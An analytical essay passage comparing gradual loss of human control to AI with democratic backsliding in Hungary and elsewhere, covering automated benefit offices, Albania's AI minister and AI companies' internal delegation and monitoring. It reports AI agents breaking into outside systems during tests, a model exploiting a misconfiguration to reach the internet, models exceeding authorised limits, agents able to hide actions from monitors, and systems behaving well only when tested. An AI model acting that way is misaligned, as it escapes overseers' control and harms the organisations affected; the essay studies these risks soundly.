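A backlog builds up, so the manager switches to approval by default, where recommendations take effect after two days unless a caseworker objects. Staff have time to read 200 of the 1,000 files, which they pick at random. On average, those files contain eight of the 40 mistakes, and staff catch six, so 34 wrong decisions take effect. No official considers the other 800 cases. A caseworker who disagrees with the system must also argue against its recommendation before the deadline, whereas previously no recommendation took effect until an official was satisfied with it.

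Later, staff review only exceptions, the 60 files that the system marks as doubtful. If those files contain 12 of the 40 mistakes, staff catch nine and 31 wrong decisions go out. That is three fewer than under approval by default, with less than a third of the reading, so the manager could honestly defend the change as an improvement.

However, the office can no longer tell how often the system is wrong. Finding six mistakes in 200 random files gave it a rough estimate, but it can't use the files that the system selects to judge the other 940. If a new law caused the system to make another 100 mistakes a week and mark none of them as doubtful, staff reading random files would catch 21 mistakes instead of six and know that something had changed. Staff reading only the marked files would still catch nine. Some applicants would appeal against wrong refusals, but people who are overpaid seldom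 complain.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Under approval by default, the system makes most of the benefit office's decisions, and when staff review only exceptions, they no longer see much of what is happening. The city council still decides who should qualify for help, so it keeps control of the goal but loses track of whether the office achieves it. The council could restore the random checks, but this would be harder if the experienced caseworkers had left. It would also lose some control of the goal if it began asking the same system whether the rules needed changing.

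Some benefit offices have automated parts of their decision-making, in one case without AI. Beginning in 2015, the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings, and the government demanded repayment with little human checking. The estimates were often wrong for people with irregular work, who had to disprove the debt themselves. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. It took more than four years to correct the scheme, even though the victims could complain, sue and vote. In Britain, the welfare department has used machine learning to select which requests for benefit advances its staff should examine for fraud, though staff still make the decision.

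### Albania's AI minister

Albania has made the boldest public claim of handing power to an AI system. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, a chatbot with an animated face, as a minister. *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (MercoPress, 2025) reports that he promised it would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption".

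Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website for public services, and it is unclear whether it has since decided any tenders. According to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*, political responsibility for it stayed with Rama. The state agency behind Diella also reports directly to him. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest, alleging that they had steered contracts to favoured companies. If the allegations are true, using software instead of officials to award contracts would not have removed corruption, because someone still has to buy and run the software.

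On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul parts of the decrees behind Diella's appointment. ATV's *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке* explains that the court decided it had no jurisdiction, partly because Diella is not a constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could review, so the rejection was not a finding that the appointment was constitutional. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court nevertheless held that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability.

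Diella is legally a tool, and people are responsible for whatever it does. This clearly limits its formal authority, but it would not stop an official from approving every recommendation without reading it.

Albania's plan to give members of parliament AI assistants is less famous than its AI cabinet member, but it may matter more. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports that the government expects 83 assistants to be working by the end of 2026. They are meant to brief members on sessions they missed and suggest how to respond in debates. The assistants would only advise, but legislators whose job includes checking the government would be getting that advice from a system the government promotes.

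### Work done by AI and authority held by AI

AI companies have handed far more work to AI systems than any ministry has. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

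Anthropic produced these ratings itself, based on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

The index measures who does the work, not who has authority over it. Claude can do most of a task while an employee decides whether to use the result. Diella, by contrast, has a minister's title but may do very little work.

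An AI system can gain authority through its work when nobody has time to check that work. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If reading an engineer's daily code took an hour then, it would take more than 45 hours now. Claude therefore also reviews code.

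Anthropic's October study of its own workforce also found that, in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. This waiting shows that people still give many of the instructions, but it also gives the company a reason to consult them less often.

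Anthropic's safety monitoring already resembles a system in which people review only the exceptions. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. That system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people saw roughly one transcript in a million or fewer through this channel.

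That ratio is less worrying than it sounds because most of what an agent does is trivial compared with refusing someone housing benefit, and employees also check their own agents' results as they work. But we can't tell from those 50 cases how many serious ones the automated review missed.

The one good outside look at Anthropic's research has come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining it and published its findings in November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR found human researchers still in control, with Claude helping mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed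 most of the acceleration to AI.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. His reason may be sound, but voters and legislators still have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Most companies reveal less. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds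 that existing data may not show whether human oversight is keeping pace, and proposes measures that would.

### What made companies stop

AI companies interrupted their work several times in 2026, each time after an incident or a failed test. During a security evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training as a result. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* pausing some higher-risk training for several weeks.

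In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

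These pauses count against the argument from backsliding in one respect. People saw a problem, stopped the systems and restarted them on their own terms. In OpenAI's September case this happened within two weeks, whereas Hungarians needed sixteen years to remove Orbán. For now, the companies' managers still have and use the authority to stop their systems.

But no company is known to have paused because people were gradually doing less of the work. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months without such a pause. After the incidents, companies mainly tightened security, which makes delegation safer but does not reduce it. This pattern resembles Istanbul in 2019, where voters reacted to one open breach of democratic norms after years of not reacting to smaller ones.

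Anthropic measured the slow change and published the result, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. After METR's report, McCandlish promised further analysis and new safety measures. None of this had stopped the trend by November, though only two months had passed. The record is biased towards dramatic cases, because a team that quietly goes back to reading all its code does not make the news.

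Organizations also have to detect incidents before they can react to them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

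## Where the comparison between elected leaders and AI systems holds and fails

Premise 5 is a claim about causes, so the record of democratic backsliding is a useful precedent only if the conditions that produced the backsliding are also present when people hand decisions to AI systems. Delegation to AI is gradual, as was Orbán's rebuilding of the Hungarian state, but the two might respond quite differently to resistance.

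### Small steps without a schemer

Elected leaders could defend each step because they had the votes to make it lawful and could name a respectable country with a similar rule. A manager who gives work to an AI system needs neither votes nor a foreign example. She can usually argue that the system is cheaper or faster, and she may well be right. Her stated reason is probably her real one, whereas Orbán's government often gave pretexts.

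Sound practices can also do harm in combination, as Hungary's borrowed election rules did. For example, one town might have an AI system issue parking fines and clerks hear the appeals, while another has clerks issue the fines and an AI system hear the appeals. Both keep a person in the process. If a third town copies the automated half of each, no person there looks at any case. Suppose the system gets 4 percent of fines wrong and everyone wrongly fined appeals. If clerks hear the appeals and correct three-quarters of the mistakes, 1 percent of fines stay wrong. A second copy of the system is likely to repeat the first copy's mistakes, and if it corrects only a tenth of them, 3.6 percent of fines stay wrong.

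Defensible steps are therefore even easier to find with AI, but a manager has less reason than an autocrat to keep taking them. An autocrat wants power for himself and will continue after his measures stop helping anyone else, while a manager should stop delegating when it no longer benefits her. However, delegation may keep benefiting her while it harms other people, such as rejected applicants who can't find anyone to explain the decision.

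The two cases differ more when it comes to intentions. Citizens hesitated over Erdoğan and over Poland's Law and Justice because a sincere reformer might have done many of the same things. In gradual disempowerment, everyone involved may be sincere. An observer who looks for a hidden plan will then correctly conclude that there isn't one, and may relax. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, because badly specified goals and unsafe incentives can cause disaster without malevolence. People need to know where the steps lead, and they can't learn that by studying anyone's motives.

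On the other hand, a gradual transfer of control is easier to study when the people carrying it out have nothing to hide. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research Claude leads, but would-be autocrats have not published comparable data on the courts they have captured.

AI systems might also have hidden aims. Researchers can test for these in ways that nobody could test Erdoğan, by running thousands of copies through invented situations and comparing what they do. But a system that can tell when researchers are testing it might behave well only during tests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and monitoring among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if no system had hidden aims.

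### What people get in return

The voters Svolik studied tolerated violations of democratic principles because the other candidate's policies were too far from their own. Few people feel as loyal to an AI system as they do to a party, so this mechanism starts out weaker for AI. But people still give something up when they insist on human control, and they may have to give up more over time.

A benefit applicant might accept a wait of up to three extra weeks for a person to decide her case. She would choose a human-run office that is two weeks slower than the automated one, but not one that is eight weeks slower, even though she values a human decision just as much. Polarization can decline, and a challenger like Magyar can make it easy for voters to leave a leader, but the gap between human and machine performance will probably widen if AI keeps improving.

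Companies face more pressure than applicants do, because one that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Voters in a polarized country could decide together to care more about democracy, but a company that gives more weight to human judgment when its competitors don't may go bankrupt.

People could still become loyal to AI systems. Jedlička considers both people whose income depends on AI and people who become attached to it. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such companions might defend AI systems as partisans defend their party. He finds it equally plausible that they would resent systems that supervise them and restrict their choices.

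Material benefits helped leaders win acceptance in Venezuela, Poland and El Salvador, and AI could provide many too, such as cheaper medical advice and quicker permits. These may be harder to give up than Poland's child allowance. Parents could vote out Law and Justice and keep their 500 złoty, because any government could pay it. A politician who wants to take decisions back from AI systems could not as easily promise the same services, because the systems provide them.

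AI does not have to work like patronage. A villager in rural Hungary risked losing her job if she voted against the mayor. Someone who campaigns against automated permitting will still get her permit, unless the people who control the system use it to punish critics.

Acceptance also depends on results. Orbán lost after years of stagnation. AI could raise a country's output while putting many of its people out of work. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. How widely people accept AI will therefore depend largely on who gets the gains.

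### Habits that are hard to break

Of the forms of normalization, copying seems the most likely to carry over to AI. Two rival parties can restrain each other because each knows whom to punish for changing the rules in its own favor. A firm that keeps people in charge has no comparable way to punish hundreds of competitors that don't, and it loses business to them in the meantime. Precedent should carry over too, because an agency that has automated housing benefit can cite that success when it wants to automate disability benefit.

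Habituation is less certain. Americans did not become more tolerant of violations when their democracy declined quickly in 2025, but delegation to AI attracts much less news coverage than a president's fight with the courts. Delegation also often breaks no rule, so people may have nothing to object to.

In 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh published a scenario that she compared to a boiling frog, which supposedly stays in a pot because the water warms slowly. In Jedlička's summary, AI contributes to manipulation, security threats, surveillance and distrust, economic disruption, and rights violations. Each does limited harm, but together they weaken society until a series of events causes an irreversible collapse. Everyone would notice that collapse, whereas most democratic backsliding includes no event that obvious.

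Still, she points out that damage can build up across areas that different people watch, as it can in backsliding. Suppose a society has five independent safeguards, each with a 95 percent chance of holding in a crisis. The chance that all five hold is 77 percent. If each weakens to 80 percent, that chance drops to 33 percent, although each regulator sees only a 15-point decline in their own safeguard.

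Elected leaders and AI systems can both become hard to remove, but for different reasons. Orbán made himself harder to remove by rewriting the election law and appointing allies to nine-year terms. Today's AI systems have no such legal protection, and an office can usually cancel its contract, but delegation to AI becomes hard to reverse as other things come to depend on it.

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, but he also explains how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others can lock in a technology that was never clearly the best. Before the Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and the Union's victory largely determined which became the standard. A railway that later preferred another gauge would have had to replace its track and trains, and could no longer have exchanged traffic with its neighbours.

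People can also lose the skills they would need to take decisions back. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments that use very advanced AI to allocate resources. They respond to visible crises and neglect slow risks, and each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention. Human deliberation starts to seem too slow, so institutions delegate more of it, and eventually too few people have the expertise to challenge the systems, which keep applying values that people chose decades earlier. Citizens still vote and officials keep their formal authority. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and some protection for high-impact issues.

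Those dates follow from the simulation's assumptions, and "no return" may be too strong. An office with 20 experienced caseworkers that loses a tenth of them every year and hires nobody has seven left after ten years. If each caseworker, including the newly trained, can train one newcomer every two years, and nobody else leaves, the office will have more than 20 again in four years. If the decline lasts 22 years, only two are left and rebuilding takes eight years. Recovery becomes slower but stays possible until the last expert leaves, and even then the office might find teachers elsewhere. Sahoo's better argument is that institutions will not want to pay for rebuilding. An office that can get an answer from a machine today has little reason to fund eight years of training.

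In 2026, AI companies paused after break-ins and failed tests but not over AI's growing share of the work, which fits the idea that visible crises get the attention. However, neglect of slow risks is common but not inevitable. Governments, for example, pay to inspect dams for decades without waiting for each one to crack.

### Nobody to vote out and no date for the vote

Orbán could choose which checks to remove. Suppose a state has ten checks on its government, and removing a particular three would make the rest useless. A leader who knows which three they are can reach his goal in three steps. A process that removes three at random would pick those three once in 120 times. Gradual disempowerment needs no planner, so it could go on for a long time without removing the most important checks. But competition tends to remove whatever takes the most time and money, which often means careful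 human review, so the checks it removes are not random.

Without a planner, it is also unclear whom to replace. Hungarians could begin to repair their democracy by voting out one prime minister and his party's majority. But a new minister who takes over an automated benefit office has the same budget and backlog as her predecessor, and might automate more of its work. However, no one has rewritten the election law or taken over the television news to protect the software, so voters who wanted people to decide their cases again could still choose a government to arrange it in a fair election.

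Unlike an elected leader, an AI system has no loyal party, which also has mixed effects. Few people have a partisan reason to defend an AI system that administers benefits, so trade unionists and religious conservatives could object to it together. But if neither main party takes up their cause, a voter who cares most about taxes or immigration has no good way to express her objection.

This could change if the two sides that Jedlička imagines, "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", become organised movements. Opponents would then have a movement to join, but loyalists might start to excuse each step because their own side had taken it, much as voters excuse their party's violations.

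Elections set a date on which citizens can vote out a government. This helps opponents coordinate, because everyone who wants change can act on the same day without persuading the others to take a risk. Even Hungary's tilted elections gave opponents this advantage. By contrast, no law requires a company or ministry to decide every four years whether to take its decisions back from AI.

Delegation can be easier to reverse in other ways, though. A manager can reverse it on any working day without winning a national majority, as OpenAI's managers showed when they paused training. Whether she does depends on how often something prompts her to consider it. If each institution has a 5 percent chance of a serious review each month, only 9 percent would go four years without one. If people become used to the system and the monthly chance falls to 1 percent, 62 percent would.

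### Whether people would push back

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, and his objection does not depend on the Luddites having won. He argues that people act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If enough people expect AI to take over their institutions, they may restrict it long before it could, and so prevent the takeover they predicted. He calls this a "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of extremely advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology.

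He acknowledges that current protests are too small to do this, but they already include hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Revolutions have often surprised even their participants, so a quiet public is weak evidence that people have accepted what is happening. Hungary's 2026 election supports him on this point.

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, so it does not answer him directly, but its argument that AI weakens people's means of responding is a partial reply. A small model shows how much depends on this. Let *x* be the share of an institution's decisions that AI makes. Suppose that delegation spreads by 0.2*x* a year, while people push back by *kx*², where *k* is the strength of their resistance. The yearly change is

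0.2*x* − *kx*².

If *k* stays at 0.4, delegation stops growing when AI makes half of the decisions. Resistance then works as Jedlička expects, without a ban on the technology. If people instead lose their ability to resist as AI replaces them, so that *k* = 0.4(1 − *x*), resistance is never strong enough to stop delegation, which spreads until AI makes every decision.

Even with stronger resistance, delegation can either level off or keep growing. With *k* = 1 − *x*, it normally settles at about 28 percent. But if an emergency pushed it above about 72 percent, it would keep growing, because too few people would be able to resist. Even if both sides accept that people fight back, they still have to estimate how quickly delegation weakens that resistance to settle their dispute, and neither offers measurements.

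Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues barely consider open conflict and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution. The criticism is fair, since their scenario is supposed to cover whole societies. But he concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns that although societies have escaped technological traps before, they are not guaranteed to escape this one.

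A different objection, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes to a 2021 work by Lee, is that people can't lose control they never had. This has some force. Even if most citizens want a company to switch off a data centre today, they cannot count on it happening, because the company has property rights, lawyers and allies in parliament, all of which companies had before AI.

But Hungarians did not fully control their government before 2010 either, and they still lost much of the control they had. The same paper treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level. An automated benefit office may give a minister more control over spending while an applicant loses the chance to argue with an official. Saying "humanity" has kept or lost control would hide this difference.

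*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a more practical test, under which delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people no longer have a realistic way to revise it. They still have one if they can make effective decisions, have a replacement for the system, and have institutions able to order the change. In 2026, Hungary turned out to have a realistic way to reverse its democratic backsliding, but it would have been hard to be sure of that after Orbán's landslide in 2022. The same uncertainty could make it difficult to recognise when delegation to AI becomes permanent.

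### When a leader uses AI to replace officials

The comparison with backsliding is much closer if an elected leader controls the AI systems. Autocrats depend on people who may refuse their orders, as soldiers did in Peru in 2022. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could end this dependence by building an automated army and police force that obeyed him completely.

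Civil servants can obstruct a leader too. Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of 50 officials, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of refusing publicly or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is 78 percent. If AI can replace all but three of them, the chance falls to 9 percent. In practice, officials influence one another, and a leader who has already filled the ministries with loyalists gains less from replacing them with AI. Turkey's mass dismissals after 2016 removed many potential objectors without AI.

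A leader may inherit an automated administration instead of building one. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that automates its administration in good faith and then loses office to an autocrat. To make AI decisions reviewable, the first government sets stable criteria for what passes and what gets flagged. The autocrat inherits these criteria and can use them to learn which measures will pass. He drafts a measure, submits it for review, changes whatever was flagged and tries again. Human officials would probably judge his drafts less consistently, and one of the officials might leak them.

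Some made-up numbers show why repeated attempts matter in this model. Suppose that 1 percent of his drafts would both pass review and weaken a check on his power, and that half of those would stay in force long enough to matter. Each attempt then has a 0.5 percent chance of success. With 20 attempts at each of ten decision points, his chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

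If the rules allow him only three attempts at each point, it is 14 percent. If he keeps his 200 attempts but courts act faster, so that only a tenth of the harmful measures last, it is 18 percent.

Peterson also finds that more detailed procedures can first reduce the danger and then increase it. Suppose that without good records an autocrat has a 40 percent chance of succeeding by openly breaking the rules and a 5 percent chance by exploiting them. Better records might change these to 10 and 10 percent, and very detailed, uniform procedures to 8 and 25 percent. The chance that at least one method works falls from 43 to 19 percent, then rises to 31. This pattern depends on reforms making decisions easier to predict as well as easier to audit, because auditing alone reduces the risk in his model. The paper has no data on real governments, so it shows how the danger could arise but not how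 common it is.

In this model, automation can ratchet up even without an autocrat in power. A government may expand automation during a budget crisis, and later democratic governments may reverse only part of the expansion because they have come to rely on the system. An autocrat could then inherit more automation than any of those governments would have chosen from the start.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous agents may break the law or undermine the regime, and a machine can only simulate loyalty to a party or nation. Automation could also leave many citizens unemployed and angry. These are real problems for a dictator, but he may not need sincere loyalty from a machine that reliably follows orders. The better argument is that he may not be able to make it reliable. If he replaces his police with systems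 he can't fully check, he risks losing control to the systems themselves or to anyone who can alter their instructions.

An elected leader who used AI to weaken democracy would have the ambition, and perhaps the loyal following, that gradual disempowerment lacks. He might keep ordinary officials while they are useful and automate only the jobs whose holders could stop him. Backsliding would then be more than an analogy, because AI would be one of the tools used to carry it out.

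### Which premises carry over

Premise 1, that each step is defensible, very likely also holds for AI. Institutions can justify most delegation to AI systems without misleading anyone, and they can adopt it without a constitutional majority.

Premise 2, that the people able to stop the process mostly fail to do so in time, can be applied to AI with only moderate confidence. Fewer people have a partisan reason to ignore the problem, and a manager can reverse a decision without waiting for an election. But her company may lose ground to competitors if she does, and companies have so far stopped mainly after incidents. Premise 2 is much more likely to hold if an elected leader controls the AI systems, because he can use them against the people who would stop him.

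Premise 3, that gradualness is a cause of the failure, may be easier to defend for AI than for democracies, because a popular leader could succeed at any speed and most delegation to AI has no such leader behind it. If a government announced that AI would decide every benefit claim from Monday with no human appeal, many people who would not notice the same change over ten years would probably object. This is a plausible guess, not an experimental result, so confidence in premise 3 should also be moderate.

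Premise 4, that lost checks are hard to restore, is still weak for most AI systems in use, because offices can cancel contracts and many of the people who used to do the work are still available. The premise should become stronger as people lose the skills and other institutions come to depend on the same systems. Restoring checks will probably become slower and more expensive, but the case that it will become impossible is much weaker.

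## Rules meant to catch small steps before they add up

People who could correct a slow loss of control often don't notice it, or they notice and wait. Some safeguards depend less on their alertness. A constitution can set a fixed limit in advance, a court can judge many measures together, and an outside body can withhold money. Governments have tried all of these against elected leaders, and similar safeguards now exist for AI.

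### Term limits and the courts that enforce them

With a term limit, people don't have to judge a president's motives. Everyone knows years ahead when he must leave, so if he tries to stay, his opponents can all see it at once, which helps them act together.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, searched 106 countries for attempts to get around term limits between 2000 and August 2018, and found 60. About a third of presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay, and about two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so roughly two in nine presidents overstayed. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried and roughly one in three overstayed. Some of those who left on time would have gone anyway, so these figures don't show how many presidents the limits removed.

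None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution, and most tried to amend it. Attempts to abolish the term limit by amendment nearly always succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add just one term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think that the strongest presidents asked for the most, so this difference may not mean that modest steps are riskier.

When attempts to amend term limits failed, it was usually because of popular resistance. In Malawi in 2002, parliament came within three votes of abolishing President Bakili Muluzi's term limit. He then asked for only one more term but got much less support, because churches, students and business leaders had by then seen what he wanted and organised against him.

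Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court in the data that stopped a president. In 2005 it had let President Uribe run for a second term, reasoning that voters would still choose freely and other institutions would keep their powers. In February 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third term. The judges found procedural defects by seven votes to two. They also held, by five to four, that the change would replace the constitution rather than amend it, and that only a constituent assembly could replace it.

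The second argument was partly about accumulation. Colombia's constitution staggers the terms of officials such as constitutional judges and central bank directors so that one president cannot influence most of the appointments. Twelve years in office would have defeated that purpose, so the court did not treat a third term as a repeat of the step it had already allowed.

Uribe was very popular, but he obeyed the court. When Niger's Constitutional Court ruled against a similar referendum in 2009, President Mamadou Tandja replaced the judges and held it anyway. The army overthrew him eight days before the Colombian ruling.

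Other courts helped presidents stay in office. Between 2009 and 2017, judges in Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia ruled that term limits violated the right to take part in politics. Bolivia's court did so after voters had narrowly rejected a referendum that would have let Evo Morales run again. Nicaragua's judges also argued that it was unfair to limit presidents but not legislators.

A legislator from El Salvador's ruling party made the same argument in 2025, according to TRT Español's *Reforma histórica en El Salvador habilita a Bukele para la reelección indefinida*. The assembly then abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3. ABC News' *El Salvador's ruling party clears the way for Bukele's 3rd term* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the party ratified Bukele's candidacy for a third term.

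A term limit makes a violation easy to see, but somebody the president does not control still has to enforce it. In Colombia an independent court did so, and in Malawi organised citizens and members of the president's own party did. In El Salvador, Bukele had replaced the judges four years before he needed the limit abolished.

### One law at a time

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can bring an infringement case against a member state for breaking EU law, and Orbán could not pack the EU court that hears these cases. In 2012 the Commission started three against Hungary, over the central bank, the early retirement of judges and the removal of the data protection supervisor.

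Each case concerned a narrow legal point. The Commission treated the judges' retirement as age discrimination, although the greater danger was that the government could choose their successors. Hungary lost, but others had already filled many of the posts. The judgment on the data protection supervisor came in April 2014, about five months before his term would have ended.

In *EU Commission v. Hungary* (2013), Scheppele proposed a "systemic infringement action". The Commission would combine several laws in one case and argue that together they violated the EU's basic values, including democracy and the rule of law. A government that lost would have to repair the whole pattern. She thought the Commission could do this under its existing powers and would need new legislation only to withhold EU funds.

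A made-up example shows why combining the laws matters. Suppose a reviewer objects to any law that reduces the independence of the courts by more than 10 percent. A government passes ten laws that each reduce it by 8 percent. The reviewer never objects, but the courts keep only

0.92¹⁰ = 43 percent

of their original independence. A reviewer who compared the courts with their starting point, and objected once they had lost a fifth of their independence, would object to the third law.

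Judicial independence has no such scale, so judges would have to decide how much damage is too much. An honest government with an ambitious programme might also look guilty. And the Commission would have to wait until a pattern emerged, then prove a larger case, which could take longer.

The Commission has moved partway towards Scheppele's idea. *‘Concretised’, ‘Flanked’, or ‘Standalone’?* describes a case in which the Commission accused Hungary of violating the EU's basic values as a separate charge, alongside breaches of ordinary EU law. But the case was about one Hungarian law, not the combined effect of many.

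How quickly a rule is enforced may matter as much as how much it covers. In 2017 Hungary passed a law that made it very hard for Central European University to operate in Budapest. The university moved most of its teaching to Vienna in 2019, but the EU court did not rule against Hungary until October 2020. The advocacy group RECLAIM argues that the university might still be in Hungary if the European Commission had asked for interim measures, which suspend a law until the court decides.

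Poland shows that this can work. In 2018 its government lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, much as Hungary had done to its judges. This time the Commission asked the EU court for interim measures. That October the court ordered Poland to suspend the change, the judges went back to work, and parliament reversed the law within weeks. It was an ordinary case about a single measure, but the court acted before new judges could become established in the posts.

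### From a blocked vote to frozen money

The EU also has a political penalty. Under Article 7 of its main treaty, a government that seriously and persistently violates the EU's values can lose its vote in EU decisions. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. But every other government must first agree that the violation exists, and Poland's Law and Justice government, which faced the same procedure, promised to block the penalty. The governments held hearings for years without voting. Scheppele, Kochenov and Grabowska-Moroz, in *EU Values Are Law, after All*, conclude that Article 7 does not work and even helped disguise violations of the law as political disagreements.

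A rule adopted in December 2020 lets the EU suspend funding without a unanimous vote if failures in the rule of law threaten its budget. Suspension requires the support of only 15 of the 27 governments, as long as they represent 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission first used the rule in April 2022, just after Orbán won his fourth election in a row.

That December the governments suspended about €6.3 billion. According to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026), this was 55 percent of the commitments in three programmes. The Commission held back other funds under separate rules.

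Orbán made some concessions. His government set up an anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority, and gave judges more say in running the courts. A year after the freeze, the Commission released about $12.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026). The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions for that money, but it announced the release a day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine, and many members of the European Parliament suspected a trade.

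The money had much more effect after he lost. Magyar had promised voters he would get it released, and on 29 May 2026, within weeks of taking office, he reached a deal worth €16.4 billion, roughly 8 percent of Hungary's annual output. Cyprus Mail's *EU Commission agrees to unlock €16.4 billion for Hungary* (2026) breaks this down into €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, €4.2 billion suspended under the 2020 rule, and €2.2 billion linked to academic freedom.

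In return, Hungary applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. It also agreed to strengthen the Integrity Authority and phase out the foundations that controlled many universities, according to Pala (2026), in *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*. In October, the governments approved the release of the €4.2 billion. Hungary said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026).

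EU rules cancel suspended commitments after a time, so the delay permanently cost Hungary about €1 billion at the end of 2024. Later cancellations probably explain most of the rest of the gap between the €6.3 billion suspended and the €4.2 billion released.

Íñiguez, a legal scholar, argues that the funding rule failed, as Article 7 did. That is a fair judgment of its effect on Orbán, who kept control of the media and most public institutions. But the rule gave his challenger a popular promise to make and the new government a reason to accept limits on itself quickly. The freeze may also have hurt Orbán by weakening the economy, though Hungary had other economic problems.

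Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament who visited Budapest, found that Hungary had largely met the conditions in law, but that it was too early to tell how much the reforms would change in practice.

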